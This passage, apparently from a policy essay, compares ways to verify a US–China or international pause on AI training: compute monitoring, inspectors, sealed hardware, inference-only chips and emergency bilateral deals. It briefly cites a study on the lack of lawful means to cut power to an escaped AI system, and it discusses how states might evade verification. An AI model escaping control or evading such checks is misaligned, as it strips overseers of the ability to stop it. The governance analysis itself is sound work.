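*Monitoring first, then inspections.* Andersson Sundén and colleagues would start with a worldwide network that collects electricity data, chip export records, cloud-use patterns and data that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and others when the data showed an anomaly or a member state asked. In the treaties they studied, institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

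One original proposal is for unusual computing activity to trigger a challenge inspection automatically. Governments tend not to demand an inspection when a great power protects the suspect, and with an automatic trigger nobody would have to make an accusation.

The network would need laws in each member state requiring companies to share data. Power records alone would not identify training, and a cheating operator would not volunteer anything useful. If the network watched 1,000 data centres and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them each month, inspectors would make 120 needless visits a year. A less sensitive trigger would reduce that number but miss smaller training runs.

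One way to combine the two is to start with inspectors and add technical safeguards later. MIRI's proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would at first give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips while the coalition develops tamper-resistant features inside them. These features would later let owners use their chips for more purposes, with fewer inspections. *Article VII* of MIRI's earlier draft treaty, from If Anyone Builds It, lists methods that inspectors could use in the meantime, including cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and repeating declared work at the new agency's own facility.

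If this approach required one inspector at each of 500 sites day and night, the agency would need about 2,500 inspectors, because each post takes about five people to fill. The whole IAEA has about that many employees. The inspectors would also depend heavily on operators' records, and repeating work at the agency's facility could mean taking secret models out of the building. Switching to devices is also risky. The chip features might not be widespread until 2032 to 2034, and governments tired of paying for inspectors might withdraw them before anyone had properly tested the replacements.

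The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a halt followed by a monitored restart in its AI 2040 scenario, known as Plan A. The United States and China first pause research that makes AI more capable and declare their chips. *Introducing Plan A* explains that the two countries would then move the chips to licensed data centres, which each side's auditors could inspect. Monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare, and the auditors would make sure it was installed and working.

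A full shutdown would be the easiest to check. Switched-off chips give off almost no heat, so satellite images could show whether the cooling equipment at a large site was running, and inspectors could seal the power supply. But a shutdown would cut off everyone who uses AI. If services kept running and only training stopped, inspectors would again have to tell training from inference.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests some simple ways to do so. Unplugging the cables between racks, or limiting how much data they carry, would slow training much more than inference, because small groups of chips can answer users separately. Operators could also erase the chips' memory regularly to remove secret checkpoints, and verifiers could recompute a sample of outputs to limit hidden traffic. To be effective, the wipes might have to happen every few minutes, and the recomputation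 might have to reduce hidden traffic to less than 0.01 per cent of capacity. The paper reports that no prototype is known to reach either level.

Governments would also need the power to stop their own companies. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) find that American officials have no quick, lawful way to cut off electricity to an escaped AI system. On-site backup power also kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. They studied an emergency, but an agreed halt would face similar legal gaps unless companies cooperated or Congress acted first.

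The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, so about 300,000 of today's 20.2 million would stay hidden. If those were as fast as H100s and worked together, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about ten days. They would probably be scattered, which would slow the run, but a long halt would give their owners plenty of time to finish it.

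Long halts also tend to break down. The *Executive summary* of Plan A says that a complete and permanent pause would almost certainly collapse within a few years or decades, and that the risk of a secret project grows with time. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says the plan could fail if verification research is harder than expected. If the verification devices were late, governments would have to prolong an expensive halt or let training restart without a reliable way to check compliance.

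*Bilateral inspection with shared devices.* The United States and China could also begin with whole-lab inspection and develop better instruments together. As the instruments improved, inspectors would give up the kinds of access that expose the most secrets. Shih and colleagues discuss research on verification that both countries could trust. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is a good precedent.

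A bilateral arrangement would need only two governments to agree before it could start. But it could collapse if they quarrelled, and it would give them no right to inspect chips in Malaysia or Singapore. It would also lack a neutral body to settle attribution disputes.

An existing agency could do a limited job in any of the four:

| Combination | Needed first | Most likely failure | Job for an existing agency |
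|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, then inspections | Laws on data sharing | Missed runs or too many false alarms | The CTBTO advises on running a worldwide network |
| Inspectors, then devices | Legal access and thousands of staff | Staff shortages, or an early switch to untested devices | The IAEA trains inspectors to use seals and random sampling |
| Halt, then monitored restart | Legal power to stop companies | Devices arrive late while hidden chips keep working | The IAEA seals and monitors switched-off equipment |
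| Bilateral inspection with shared devices | A deal between two governments | A breakdown in relations | The IAEA hosts a joint laboratory or a third set of checking computers |

Sealing switched-off equipment is the closest to what the IAEA does now. The agency verified about 24,000 seals in 2025, but the world's AI chips would fill about 2.5 million servers at eight chips per server, so inspectors would have to seal rooms or power supplies rather than individual servers. Training courses and rented offices would probably be easier for the IAEA's board to approve, because they would give the agency no new powers over member states.

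### An agreement needed within six months

Governments have acted almost this quickly before. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* notes that the United States and the Soviet Union signed a hotline agreement and a partial test ban nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, although the test ban avoided inspections. CFR also attributes China's scepticism about arms control partly to the fact that it has never been through such a crisis.

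An AI disaster could create similar pressure. In Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris of the AI risk firm Gladstone AI expects a deadly incident to lead to direct talks between Trump and Xi. Harris rules out a treaty, because the Senate would have to approve it, and says the technology to verify a deal with confidence doesn't exist today.

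That is true of the devices, but an emergency deal could rely on human inspectors instead. The bilateral combination suits such a deal best, because an agreement between two leaders would need no new organisation. But the missile inspectors of 1988 needed seven months after signature to begin a simpler task, so both governments would have to choose inspectors and sites while still negotiating.

They would also have to set a high limit. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, inspectors could concentrate on the largest sites, but a limit of 10^24 FLOP would cover far more sites than they could staff in six months.

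In the first weeks, each side could declare its sites and chips, and the other could check the list against sales records and satellite images. Inspectors could then start reading company logs. At sites declared as only serving customers, technicians could unplug the cables between racks. Taps and sealed rooms would still be experimental. The IAEA could lend instructors, but it would be very unlikely to get a mandate in time.

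The two governments could also make a weaker agreement, which Daley considers, that doesn't limit training and only gives each side warning of the other's large training runs. Imperfect checks would then be easier to accept because neither side would have given up its own training.

It is unclear whether either government would accept even this much. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI is developing too fast, but far fewer might welcome Chinese inspectors at American companies. Before his September summit with Xi, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.

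### An agreement with five years to prepare

States could found a new organisation within five years if they kept to the OPCW's timetable, but they might not be able to amend the IAEA's Statute in that time. More time therefore strengthens the case for a new body, especially if many states want to join. The extra time would also make the Alva Myrdal Centre design more practical, because members could pass data-sharing laws and test the automatic trigger before anyone relied on it.

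Engineers would first need to know what to verify. Amodo wants companies and governments to say which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one kind of claim. Over the next two years, pilots could measure false alarms, and each side could try to defeat the other's devices in joint exercises. These exercises matter because a state could build a copy of the system, practise attacks on it in secret and use only the ones that worked.

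Cankaya's system would also keep records that verifiers could examine again with newer software. A state that cheated in 2032 would then have to guess which methods verifiers might have in 2035.

On-chip meters would probably still not be widespread by the end of 2031, so the first inspections would depend on off-chip devices. A different kind of chip might simplify the task. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired" pause of about ten years. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explain in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new leading models and switch to inference-only chips. These run existing models efficiently but restrict operations needed for training.

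If chips could be designed to prevent training, inspectors could learn much more by counting them, because a chip's type would limit how its owner could use it. Inspectors would still need to confirm that each design prevented training. Governments would also have to buy, destroy or monitor today's chips, because only about 2 per cent of them would break in five years at the failure rate one computing centre reported.

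Waiting has another drawback, because the limit has to fall as algorithms improve. If efficiency rose sixfold each year, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would drop to about 1.3 × 10^22 after five years, which thirteen H100s could reach in a month. If it rose threefold each year, reaching the lowered limit in a month would take about 400 H100s. The devices would improve in that time, but the training runs they had to detect would become hundreds or thousands of times smaller. The two governments could avoid some of the delay by starting with a simple bilateral agreement that covered the largest sites, then adding each device once it passed its tests.
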